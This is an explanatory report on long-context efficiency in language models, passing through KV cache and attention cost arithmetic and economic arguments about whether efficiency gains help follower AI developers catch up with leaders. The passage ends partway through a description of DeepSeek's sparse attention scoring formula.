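# Long-context efficiency and the spread of frontier AI capabilities across developers

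## What does a long context cost, and what does it mean for a capability to spread?

Long-context efficiency is how little computing, memory and, ultimately, money a language model needs to process very long inputs, such as a book, a large body of program code or the accumulated notes of an automated assistant. Input limits have grown quickly. They are measured in tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, each roughly three quarters of an English word. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) doubled its predecessor's limit from 2,048 tokens to 4,096. One year later, the models in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) accepted 128,000 tokens, and the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, accept a million.

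All of these are open-weight models, so others can download their trained parameters and run them under the developer's chosen licence. The developers have also published many of the methods that reduced the computing resources needed for long inputs. These savings might let a smaller developer do what only the leading laboratories could do before. They might equally leave the ranking of developers unchanged, since the leaders can use the same methods and have more computers to use them on. The effect depends largely on which resources are saved and on what one means by a capability "spreading".

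### Attention and the KV cache

The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle at once, including both the prompt and the output. A window of a million tokens holds about 750,000 English words. The usable context is the longest input at which a model still performs a given task at a stated accuracy, and it can be much shorter than the window.

Long inputs take a lot of computing resources mainly because of attention, the operation a model uses at each token to draw on earlier tokens. Each layer of the model turns the current token into three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query with the key of every token so far to get one score per token, then rescales the scores to add up to one. Finally, it averages the tokens' values, using the scores as weights. In symbols, the result is softmax(qKᵀ/√d)V, where q is the query, K and V stack the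 keys and values, and d is the length of one key. Each layer does this many times in parallel, in units called heads. Llama-3.1-8B, the eight-billion-parameter model used as the running example below, has 32 layers with 32 query heads each.

A token's keys and values depend only on the text up to that point, so they don't change as more text is added. The model can therefore store them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them at every step.

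A model runs in two phases. During prefill, it processes all positions in the prompt in parallel and fills the cache. During decode, it generates the output token by token, and for each new token it rereads the whole cache and adds one entry per layer. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) reports that a prompt of about 3,800 tokens, or roughly a dozen pages, produced a 557 MB cache with the small model Qwen3-4B.

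Doubling the length of a prompt roughly quadruples the attention work in prefill but only doubles the size of the cache. Each token is scored against its own key and the key of every earlier token, so token number 1,000 needs 1,000 scores, and a prompt of n tokens needs n(n+1)/2 scores per head. The cache grows by the same number of bytes with every token.

### The size of the cache

The number of bytes follows from the design of the model:

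bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The leading 2 is there because the model stores a key and a value. For Llama-3.1-8B, with 32 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head dimension of 128 and two bytes per number, the product is 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB, per token. At the full window of 131,072 tokens, a single request takes 16 GiB. *HieraSparse* (Wang and Wang, 2026) gives the same figure and describes it as on a par with the model's weights. At one million tokens, the cache would take about 131 GB, which is more than the 80 GB of memory on an Nvidia H100, one of the processors (GPUs) on which such models run.

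Llama-3.1-8B already saves memory through grouped-query attention. It has 32 query heads but only 8 key-value heads (the 8 in that calculation), so four query heads share each stored key and value. With a key-value head for every query head, the full-window cache would be 64 GiB. *Llama 2* adopted the method for its larger models because the cache had become a bottleneck, and reported that heads can share keys and values "without much degradation of performance". For Llama-3-70B, *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) puts the cache of a 128,000-token request at about 336 GB without sharing and 42 GB with it.

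Grouped-query attention is now the usual baseline, and the savings claimed for newer designs depend heavily on whether they are compared with it. The same paper computes that DeepSeek-V3, which stores keys and values in compressed form, needs 57 times less cache per layer than it would with unshared heads. The saving is about 3.6 times when compared with a layer of Llama-3-70B, which uses grouped-query attention.

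The table applies the formula to five open-weight models, all with a head dimension of 128 and two bytes per number. *RefineKV* (2026) gives the settings for Qwen2.5-7B, and *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) gives them for the other four.

| Model | Layers | Key-value heads | Cache per token | Cache at 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 4 | 56 KiB | 7 GiB |
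| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 8 | 128 KiB | 16 GiB |
| Llama-2-13B | 40 | 40 | 800 KiB | 100 GiB |
| Llama-3-70B | 80 | 8 | 320 KiB | 40 GiB |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 126 | 8 | 504 KiB | 63 GiB |

The entry for Llama-2-13B is hypothetical, since its context window ends at 4,096 tokens. Still, it shows that cache size depends only loosely on model size. A 13-billion-parameter model without shared heads would need a larger cache than a 405-billion-parameter model with them.

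### When attention overtakes the rest of the model

A FLOP, the unit of computing work, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Apart from attention, a model with N parameters uses about 2N FLOP per token, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. For Llama-3.1-8B, that is about 16 billion FLOP per token, regardless of the input's length.

Attention requires additional compute. For each head, scoring s earlier tokens takes 2 × s × head dimension FLOP, and averaging their values takes the same amount again. Summed over all query heads and layers, attention takes 4 × layers × width × s FLOP, where the width is the number of query heads times the head dimension, here 4,096. This equals the compute for the rest of the model when s is about 30,000 tokens. At the full window, attention takes over four times as much compute as the rest of the model. Grouped-query attention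 does not reduce this compute, because it leaves the number of query heads unchanged.

In prefill, attention matches the rest of the model's computation at a longer context, because the average prompt token has only half the prompt before it. For this model, the two are equal at a prompt length of about 61,000 tokens. Measured times fit this estimate reasonably well. In tests of models with seven and eight billion parameters, Wang and Wang found that attention can take 50% of prefill time at 64,000 tokens and 80% at 192,000. By the same estimate, a prompt of one million tokens would need about 2.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or nearly five minutes on one H100 at its full rated speed, which real workloads do not reach.

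In decode, by contrast, arithmetic takes very little of the time. An H100 can perform about 295 FLOP in the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory. Singh points out that decode for a single user performs only about one FLOP per byte of weights, so the processor spends nearly all its time waiting for data. With a full context window, Llama-3.1-8B takes about 10 milliseconds to fetch its weights and cache for one new token, and less than a tenth of a millisecond to do the calculation.

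Operators avoid part of this by serving requests in batches, so that one pass over the weights serves every request in a batch. Each request has its own cache, however, so cache reads can't be shared in the same way. Singh calculates that for the eight-billion-parameter Llama, cache traffic overtakes weight traffic at an input length of 122,500 tokens with one request at a time, but at only 3,800 with 32. These figures come from specifications rather than measurements, though the calculation is simple division.

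Shrinking the cache therefore speeds up decode by a smaller factor than the reduction in cache size. By Singh's formula, an eightfold smaller cache for Llama-3-70B on Nvidia's B200, a newer processor, makes decode 1.25 times as fast for one user with 128,000 tokens of context. Decode is 1.91 times as fast for one user with 512,000 tokens, and 4.82 times as fast for 32 users with 128,000 tokens each. The method therefore speeds up decode much more for a busy provider than for someone running a model for their own use.

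Mixture of experts, another common design, reduces the part of the computation that does not depend on context length by using only a fraction of the parameters, called the active parameters, for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, but each layer sends a token to only 6 of 384 specialised blocks, called experts, plus one expert that all tokens share. With 49 billion active parameters, the 2N term falls from 3.2 trillion FLOP to about 98 billion, though the memory must still hold all 1.6 trillion parameters. The design does not change attention or the cache, so they make up a larger share of what remains. This helps explain why developers of such models have put so much work into more efficient attention.

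### Where the costs fall

Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict trillions of tokens of text, has mostly used short sequences. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, on sequences of 4,096 and then 8,192 tokens. It used longer ones only at the end, because the computation for attention grows with the square of the sequence length. At 8,192 tokens, attention adds only about 4% to that model's other computation, so eliminating it would have saved little.

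*DeepSeek-V4* departs from this pattern. Training sequences grew from 4,000 tokens to 16,000, then 64,000, and finally one million. DeepSeek trained the smaller model, V4-Flash, with ordinary attention for the first trillion tokens, then switched at the 64,000 stage to sparse attention, which takes less compute, and kept it for the rest of training. The run covered 32 trillion tokens, so most of it seems to have taken place at 64,000 or more. At that length, ordinary attention would roughly double the compute needed to train a model like Llama-3.1-8B. More efficient attention can therefore matter in pre-training too, but only to a developer who chooses to train on long sequences.

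Extending an existing model's context window takes much less compute than training the model. Meta extended the 405-billion-parameter Llama from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens in six stages, using about 800 billion tokens, or around 5% of the total implied by its training compute. Even if every sequence had been full length, the extension would have used less than a tenth of the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. It also required engineering to split each long sequence across 16 GPUs and keep them at 38% of their rated speed, compared with 41 to 43% for short sequences. Some developers can extend the window without further training. The experiments in *RefineKV* extend Qwen2.5-7B from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens by rescaling how the model encodes positions, a setting the model's developers recommend. A model extended this way may not be able to use all of the longer window.

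Reinforcement learning comes later and is more affected by context length. The model writes many attempts at a task, a checker scores them, and training adjusts the parameters to favour the attempts that scored well. Writing the attempts is decode work, so it involves a lot of waiting for memory. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) collects earlier measurements in which writing the attempts took roughly 70%, 85% and over 90% of the time in a training step. *SortedRL* (2026) also reports 70% for attempts of up to 16,000 tokens, and attributes the slowness to constantly reloading weights and caches.

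Attempts also tend to get longer as training goes on. *Libra* (2026) reports that in one test, on a multi-step task, the average attempt grew from about 2,500 to about 11,500 tokens. Singh estimates that in a batch of 32, the cache becomes larger than the weights well before 11,500 tokens. In another *Libra* test, the longest tenth of the attempts took more than half of the generating time, while processors that had finished stood idle.

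Other evidence suggests that more efficient attention would speed up some training less. *RollArt* (2025) examined training on tasks in which the model acts in a simulated environment, and found that generation took only 54% of an average step of 366 seconds. Running the environments and updating the model also take time, which more efficient attention would not reduce. Halving generation time would shorten a step by 45% if generation took 90% of it, but by only 27% for a step like *RollArt*'s. Halving is a generous assumption, since attention accounts for only part of generation time.

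Serving users is the one cost that recurs for as long as a model has customers. Once an H100 holds the 16 GB of weights of Llama-3.1-8B, it has about 64 GB left, which is room for 59 requests of 8,192 tokens or three at the full window. The provider must therefore spread the price of the machine over far fewer requests when they are long. When requests begin with the same text, the server can save memory by storing that part of the cache once, but it can't do this for documents that only one user has. *KV-LTM* (2026), a proposal for keeping caches as the memory of personal assistants, calculates that a 500-token set of instructions takes up 65.5 MB, however many sessions use it.

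### Three ways for a capability to spread

When one of these costs falls, a capability may spread, which can mean three different things. More developers may be able to train a model of a given level. More organisations may be able to host or adapt such a model once someone else has trained it. Or more people may be able to buy its output.

Two releases from the same week show the difference between being able to buy a capability and being able to run it. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, and DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V4-Pro a day later. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, lists GPT-5.5 under "API access", which means that customers can send prompts to the developer's servers and pay for the answers. The release let more people buy a certain level of performance, but it gave nobody else the means to run the model. Epoch AI lists DeepSeek-V4-Pro under "open weights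 (unrestricted)", so anyone with enough machines could host it from the day of release.

Neither release enabled anyone else to train such a model. DeepSeek published its design, but Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A thousand H100s running at about 40% of their rated speed, the rate Meta achieved, would need more than nine months to do that much computation.

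Reducing the costs above would affect these kinds of spread differently. Cheaper serving helps hosts directly, and helps buyers if the provider lowers its prices. Cheaper reinforcement learning helps anyone who trains or adapts models, including large developers. Savings on attention barely reduce the cost of pre-training on short sequences, which took most of the budget for the largest Llama 3 model. Cheaper long inputs could therefore bring many new users and hosts but hardly any new frontier developers.

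The frontier here means the best performance any model has reached by a given date. Lag is the time between the first model to reach some level of performance and the first model from another group, such as open-weight models, to reach the same level. Measuring either requires a common scale. The most convenient is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 126, GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-5.5 scores 158. These scores are estimates with wide margins (155 to 166 for GPT-5.5), so a difference of a point or two between models means little.

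Epoch AI calculates a lag for each calendar day and publishes the average. For each day, it takes the open-weight model with the highest ECI so far and finds the latest date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The lag is the time between the two dates. To test significance, Epoch AI randomly resamples the benchmark results many times and recalculates the scores. It counts the open-weight model as level if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. This lenient rule gives an average lag of four months for January to May 2026, compared with six months under a rule that requires a strictly higher score.

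Epoch AI says its method may understate the gap for two reasons. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and leading laboratories do not always release their best models. A general index is also limited for comparing long-context performance, because two models with the same ECI can differ greatly in how much of a long input they can use and in what it costs to run them on it.

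## Does theory predict that efficiency gains help followers or leaders?

Efficiency gains make a capability cheaper to produce for the leading developer as well as for followers. No one in this literature disputes that followers then reach today's level of capability sooner. Researchers disagree about what happens to the gap between followers and the leader, which depends on how performance rises with spending and on whether a new method works as well for a small developer as for a large one.

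### The access effect and the performance effect

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes training as converting investment into compute, then compute into performance. Hardware prices determine how much compute b an investment i buys (b = f_h(i)), and algorithmic efficiency determines how much performance p that compute yields (p = f_a(b)). Combining the two gives p = f_a(f_h(i)), so a given investment yields more performance as hardware and algorithms improve. The cost of a fixed result can fall quickly. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

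Efficiency gains shift the whole curve on a graph of performance against investment. A given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. This is the access effect, and it corresponds to the horizontal distance between the old and new curves. The vertical distance corresponds to the performance effect, which is the extra performance every developer gets for a given investment.

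Suppose a capability costs $100 million to train and a follower has $10 million. If the cost falls threefold each year, the follower can afford the capability after log 10 / log 3, or about 2.1 years. If it falls sixfold, the wait is 1.3 years. In either case, the cost has fallen tenfold by then, so the leader's $100 million buys training that would have cost $1 billion at the start, and the follower is still a factor of ten behind. Faster cost declines shorten the follower's wait but don't change which developer reaches a capability first.

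The example keeps both budgets constant, as the basic model does. In the conference version of the paper, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) list two further simplifications: everyone has equal access to efficiency improvements, and developers can use only the models they train themselves. In reality, the largest investors have raised their spending faster than others and may keep some improvements secret, both of which widen the gap. Releasing a model's weights narrows it, because recipients get the model without paying to train it.

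On this account, leaders keep their advantage as long as extra performance is still valuable. Where performance has a ceiling, followers catch up because the access effect continues after the performance effect ends. For example, classifiers for handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, which left little to gain. Even at a ceiling, a leader may keep its customers because switching is inconvenient. In a contest such as algorithmic trading, a very small edge over a competitor can be worth a great deal.

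Some testimony suggests that developers do use their efficiency savings to improve performance. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as writing that companies put the gains in cost efficiency entirely into training smarter models. But Pilz and his co-authors make no claim about the slope of their curve, so their model predicts the order in which developers reach a capability, but not the size of the leader's advantage.

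### The case for convergence

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that it will eventually be almost nothing. They start from a scaling law, a formula that researchers fitted to many training runs. It relates compute C to the loss L, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

More compute cannot reduce the loss below 1.7. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the loss above that level, so each successive tenfold increase reduces the loss by less.

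They then compare two developers who both start by spending $1,000 on a training run. The "meek" one keeps spending that amount on every run, while the leader multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year. For both, hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms improve 2.8-fold. Effective compute, meaning compute multiplied by algorithmic gains since the start, therefore grows about 3.9-fold a year for the meek developer and 14-fold for the leader.

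With these numbers, the difference in loss peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. It falls to 0.09 after ten years, when the leader is spending about 336,000 times as much, and to 0.01 after twenty. The timing depends on the scaling law's exponent. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson put the peak at about ten years when they use an older scaling law, in which loss falls more slowly.

Under the same assumptions, the gap between the two developers narrows in loss but widens in time. After t years, the meek developer has the effective compute that the leader had after 0.52t years. Its lag therefore grows by almost half a year every year, and after a decade it is nearly five years behind, even though the leader's loss is only slightly lower.

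The paper predicts much faster convergence for people who only want to run models. It cautiously estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls 9-fold a year, and it assumes that being able to afford to run a model ten times larger is equivalent to having a hundred times more training compute. Users therefore soon reach the best available model, and the gap closes. This prediction applies to buyers and hosts of models but implies little about new developers, because it requires someone else to have trained the model and to offer it for use. The data are suggestive at best. Among models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, the gap to the best score on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, shrank. When model size is held fixed instead of price, the gap looks constant or even growing.

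A small difference in loss matters little only if loss tracks what people value, and the same research group has since qualified its conclusion on this point. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under these growth assumptions, the two developers' scores must converge in the long run on any measure with an upper bound, such as the percentage of correct answers. On an unbounded measure, their scores converge only if the measure grows very slowly, at less than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. If the measure rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute, the gap between the developers widens by the same amount every year.

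Epoch AI's index, the ECI, seems to be a measure of this kind. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe its method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assign each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and use the difference to predict the model's score. Unlike individual benchmarks, the capability scale has no maximum, because harder benchmarks extend it. Within families of models that share a training recipe, they treat capability as linear in the log of training compute, with an average slope of 0.168 units per unit of natural log.

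The ECI has not levelled off, which suggests that diminishing returns are not yet compressing the top of this scale. It rose by 24 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5 (roughly ten points a year), and by another 8 in the eight and a half months to GPT-5.5 (roughly eleven a year). Ho and colleagues found that the frontier rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, but their test for such accelerations is unreliable. It detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none.

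With a slope of 0.168, a leader whose spending grows 3.57-fold a year moves about 0.21 units further ahead of a fixed-budget developer each year, so the fixed-budget developer never catches up on this scale. The gap grows by roughly five ECI points a year, if the 1.05 units between GPT-4 and GPT-5 correspond to the 24 ECI points between them.

This counts against the general form of the convergence argument, but less than it may appear to. The continued rise of the frontier is evidence about the leaders' returns, but it does not measure the gap between leaders and followers, and nobody has tracked a developer who spends the same sum every year. Real followers also raise their budgets. If leader and follower both increase their compute fivefold a year while algorithms improve sixfold, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute stays about eight months behind. Epoch AI measures an average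 lag of four months for open-weight models, which is much closer to eight months than to 2.1 years.

The same number of points also matters more in some areas than in others. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of chess, where engines may keep improving indefinitely even though a cheap phone already beats the world champion. For long inputs, accuracy at finding a clause in a 200-page contract cannot exceed 100%, so followers should eventually match the leaders on that measure, but the longest input a model can use reliably has no such limit.

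Tasks with many steps fall in between. If a task requires p correct answers in a row, the chance of success is the single-answer accuracy raised to the power p, and Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson find that the leader's advantage lasts longer as p grows. They are unsure whether their argument covers models that learn from synthetic data or reinforcement learning. The scaling law describes how well a model predicts a fixed body of human text, but reinforcement learning changes what the model is learning. This uncertainty matters here because reinforcement learning involves long attempts, which make efficient attention valuable.

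### Gains that appear only at large scale

Both arguments so far are based on the assumption that an efficiency gain saves the same fraction of compute at every scale, so a method that halves the compute needed for a small run would also halve it for a frontier run. If some methods save a larger fraction at larger scale, efficiency progress favours the developers with the most compute.

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) sort innovations by how their compute-equivalent gain changes with scale. This gain is the compute that the old method needs to reach a given performance, divided by the compute that the new method needs. They call an innovation compute-independent if the gain is similar at small and large scale, and compute-dependent if it is slight or negative at small scale and substantial at large scale.

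From published results, the study estimates a gain of 20 to 50 times for the transformer, the attention-based design that nearly all current language models use. It estimates 7 to 11 times for mixture of experts and 4.8 to 7 times for sparse attention, in which each token draws on only some of the earlier ones. It classes all three as compute-dependent. The gains from compute-independent methods are much smaller, at about 1.7 times each for rotary position encoding (a way of telling the model how far apart two tokens are) and layer normalisation (which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range). Josephson, who worked on the study, suggests that compute-dependent innovations account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain.

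To test the classification, the team trained small versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Each run lasted 50,000 steps. They compared how many steps each variant needed to reach the same loss as the unmodified model. In this comparison, a value below 1 means the method wasted compute.

| Method | Class | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
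|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Multi-query attention is the extreme form of grouped-query attention, in which all heads share one key and one value. FlashAttention reorganises the attention calculation to avoid slow memory transfers.

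The first two rows move in the direction that the classification predicts. However, the experiment is weak evidence about frontier training. The larger model is only about twice the size of the smaller, and neither compute-dependent method beat the baseline. The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent methods fell by almost half. The reported results also appear inconsistent. At the larger size, sparse attention reached a lower loss than the baseline (3.418 against 3.542), which should give a gain above 1 by the paper's definition, but the reported gain is 0.96.

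For attention methods, the classification also conflates input length with the amount of compute, which can vary separately. Sanderson and colleagues call sparse attention compute-dependent because it helps on very long inputs, which usually take a lot of compute. But the saving depends on input length, so a small developer who adapts an eight-billion-parameter model to 128,000 tokens also has a lot of attention compute to save. Some of the benefit also comes when the model generates text rather than during training. When multi-query attention was introduced, it saved essentially nothing in training but cut the time to generate a token from 46 microseconds to 3.8.

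Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence for scale dependence in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of language model that reads text one token at a time, at sizes up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. By contrast, a transformer without four of the main refinements made since 2017 improved with scale at nearly the same rate as a modern one, so those refinements seem to help small and large developers about equally.

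They then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the typical training compute of a notable model in 2023, and estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times over the LSTM. The switch to transformers contributes a factor of 352, and Chinchilla scaling, which divides compute better between model size and training data, contributes another 3.7. Together they account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the whole gain might be only 20 times, less than the 32 times that hardware alone would gain from a decade of Moore's law. They conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with a lot of compute much more than those with little.

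The exact factors deserve little trust, because they extend a trend from tiny models across several orders of magnitude and because few researchers have ever tried to tune LSTMs for large scale, but the direction is more convincing. It implies little for a follower today, since both innovations are public and every serious developer already uses them. Gundlach and colleagues show that the measured gain depends heavily on the baseline. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers gains 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a constant factor of two. The poor scaling of LSTMs therefore doesn't put a follower who already trains transformers any further behind.

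Scale dependence would hurt followers more in the search for the next method. An idea that only works at large scale looks useless to someone who can only test it on a small model. Tom Davidson, another researcher, objects that developers can extrapolate from small experiments. Josephson agrees but replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may use dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than most outsiders can use. Publication removes this disadvantage. Once DeepSeek has shown that an attention method works in a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, followers know it can work without repeating the test at that size.

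### How fast efficiency improves

The waiting times of 2.1 and 1.3 years depend entirely on the assumed rate of progress. Published estimates of that rate range from about threefold to sixtyfold a year, in large part because they measure different things.

The lowest estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which compares 103 transformers with 127 other language models, mostly older. It finds that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves about every eight months, or falls 2.8-fold a year. Ho and colleagues instead measure the compute needed to reach a given capability score. They use three families of Llama models to estimate how much capability improves with extra compute, and attribute the remaining improvement at the frontier to better algorithms. Their central estimate is sixfold a year, but it depends heavily on the family, at fivefold with the first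 Llama models, fourfold with Llama 2 and twentyfold with Llama 3.1. The full range is from no progress to fiftyfold a year.

A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, estimates "catch-up" progress, the rate at which compute requirements fall for a capability that somebody has already reached. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a headline figure of sixtyfold per year and a median across capability levels of sixteenfold. The researcher expects about twentyfold over the coming year. Commenters thought these figures too high, because developers increasingly tune models to the benchmarks and test questions leak into training data over time. Newer models also reason at greater length, which moves some of the compute from training to use.

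The last column of the table applies each rate to the $100 million example, with hardware prices held fixed.

| Estimate | What it measures | Fall in compute per year | Time until $10 million is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Compute for a given loss | 2.8× | 2.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues | Compute for a given capability score, at the frontier | 6× (1× to 50×) | 1.3 years (7 months to never) |
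| MIRI, median | Compute to match an existing capability | 16× | 10 months |
| MIRI, author's expectation | The same, over the next year | 20× (2× to 200×) | 9 months (5 months to 3.3 years) |
| MIRI, headline | Compute to match an existing capability | 60× | 7 months |

Catch-up progress corresponds most closely to the access effect, so the higher figures, if right, are the relevant ones for a follower. Frontier estimates leave out some of what a follower can do. For example, Ho and colleagues exclude models trained by distillation (on another model's outputs), because the student's total does not include the compute used to train the teacher. A follower with access to a teacher can save that compute.

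The low estimates have more support, though less than their number suggests. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, lists three, all between threefold and fourfold a year: the halving time of eight months, a guess by Amodei, and an estimate inferred from the prices of open models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the annual efficiency gain at severalfold, possibly tenfold or more, and warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change an estimate by nearly a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the improvement may come from better training data. If so, how fast a follower can catch up depends less on published methods than on access to good data, which a leader can more easily keep to itself.

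### The limit on savings from cheaper attention

None of these rates says how much comes from attention, but simple arithmetic sets an upper limit. Let the total cost of some activity be 1, and let attention make up a share s of it. If attention becomes k times cheaper and nothing else changes, the new total is the untouched part, 1 − s, plus the reduced part, s/k. The total cost therefore falls by a factor of

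1 / (1 − s + s/k)

Even if attention became free, the factor could not exceed 1/(1 − s).

| Attention's share of cost | Attention 2× cheaper | Attention 10× cheaper | Attention free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.02× | 1.04× | 1.04× |
| 10% | 1.05× | 1.10× | 1.11× |
| 50% | 1.33× | 1.82× | 2.00× |
| 80% | 1.67× | 3.57× | 5.00× |

The first row is close to the pre-training of the largest Llama 3 model on sequences of 8,192 tokens. If attention accounts for 10% of the cost, a tenfold improvement in attention reduces a $100 million training run to $91 million. Ordinary algorithmic progress, at a threefold annual rate, achieves the same saving in about a month. If attention accounts for 80%, the improvement reduces the cost to $28 million, equivalent to 14 months of progress. Even if attention became free, the run would fit within a $10 million budget only if attention had made up at least 90%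 of the original cost.

Shares that high occur mainly when a provider serves many long requests at once. Singh's estimates for Llama-3-70B with 128,000 tokens of context imply that cache reads take about 23% of decode time for one user and 91% for 32 users. Making the cache ten times smaller would make decoding 1.26 times as fast for one user and 5.4 times as fast for 32. A busy provider serving software agents is in a situation like the 32-user case, because the agents keep their whole history in context as they work through long tasks.

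The gain for reinforcement learning lies between those for pre-training and serving. If generating attempts takes 90% of a training step and cache reads take half of the generation time, s is 45%, and making those reads ten times faster speeds up training by about 1.7 times. With longer attempts, where cache reads take three quarters of the generation time, the speedup is 2.5 times. In a setup like *RollArt*'s, where generation takes only 54% of the step, the two speedups fall to 1.3 and 1.6 times.

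The formula does not depend on the developer's size, so a leader and a follower who divide their spending in the same way save the same proportion, and the ratio between their budgets stays the same. The proportion differs only if they divide their spending differently, and it is largest for the developer that spends the largest share on long reinforcement-learning attempts and serving agents. A follower who specialises in such work could therefore save a larger proportion than a leader with a broader business. But a leader who already runs agents for millions of customers would save a similar proportion of a much larger bill, and could spend the savings on its next model.

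## How do compression and sparse attention make long contexts cheaper?

A developer's savings on long inputs depend on how much a new design reduces the computation and memory that attention requires. DeepSeek's designs are the best-documented example, because the company has published a technical report on each generation from DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in September 2026. The memory needed to cache a million tokens fell from about 70 GB in the first of these models to 0.9 GB in the last.

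Attention uses compute, memory to store the KV cache, and bandwidth to read it. A design can reduce one of these and leave the others unchanged, or even increase them. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) distinguishes three ways to shrink the cache: put fewer numbers in each entry, merge several tokens into one entry, or let several layers share the same entries. The savings multiply, so if each method halves the cache, using all three leaves an eighth of it. Storing each number in fewer bits multiplies the savings again. Sparse attention instead keeps the full cache, but the model reads only a small part of it.

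### Fewer numbers per token

Unlike grouped-query attention, multi-head latent attention gives every head its own keys and values, but it stores them in compressed form. As DeepSeek explains in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model takes a token's hidden state h, the list of numbers that represents the token at that layer, and multiplies it by a learned matrix W to get a much shorter list, the latent vector c. Two more learned matrices for each head i turn c into that head's key and value:

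c = W h,  kᵢ = Uᵢ c,  vᵢ = Vᵢ c

The cache holds only the latent vector c, which in DeepSeek-V3 has 512 numbers per token in every layer. Ordinary attention would store 32,768, because the model has 128 heads, each with a key and a value of 128 numbers.

The model doesn't have to reconstruct the keys. The product of a query q with the key Uᵢc equals the product of Uᵢᵀq with c, so the model can transform the query once and compare it with every stored latent vector. This shortcut fails if the key also encodes the token's position, because rotary encoding rotates each key by an angle that depends on that position. DeepSeek therefore stores position in a separate key of 64 numbers, which all heads share.

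DeepSeek-V3 caches 576 numbers per token in each layer. At two bytes per number and 61 layers, the cache takes 70,272 bytes per token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) gives the same figure, 70 KB. It lists 327 KB for Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 KB for Llama-3.1-405B, which both use grouped-query attention. V3's cache is about one-seventh the size of Llama's, but a factor of about two comes from V3 having 61 layers while Llama has 126.

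Latent attention uses less memory and bandwidth but more arithmetic. With the shortcut, each head does 576 multiplications to score an earlier token and 512 to include it in the average, compared with 192 and 128 with unpacked keys and values. The processor has spare arithmetic capacity during decode, but latent attention uses most of it. All 128 heads work on the same 1,152 bytes per token, doing about 242 FLOP for each byte of cache. This is close to 295, the point at which arithmetic replaces memory bandwidth as the limit on an H100's speed. Shrinking the entries further would save memory but would not make attention much faster unless the model also did less arithmetic.

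### Attending to selected tokens

DeepSeek took that step in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). The report argues that open models were falling further behind closed ones, partly because the compute that ordinary attention needed on long sequences limited both serving and post-training. It names two other causes, too little spending on post-training and weaker performance as agents.

V3.2 keeps the latent cache and adds DeepSeek Sparse Attention. In each layer, a small component called the lightning indexer scores every earlier token, and the main attention then uses only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. For the current token t and an earlier token s, the score is

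I(t, s) = Σⱼ wₜⱼ · ReLU(qₜⱼ · kₛ)

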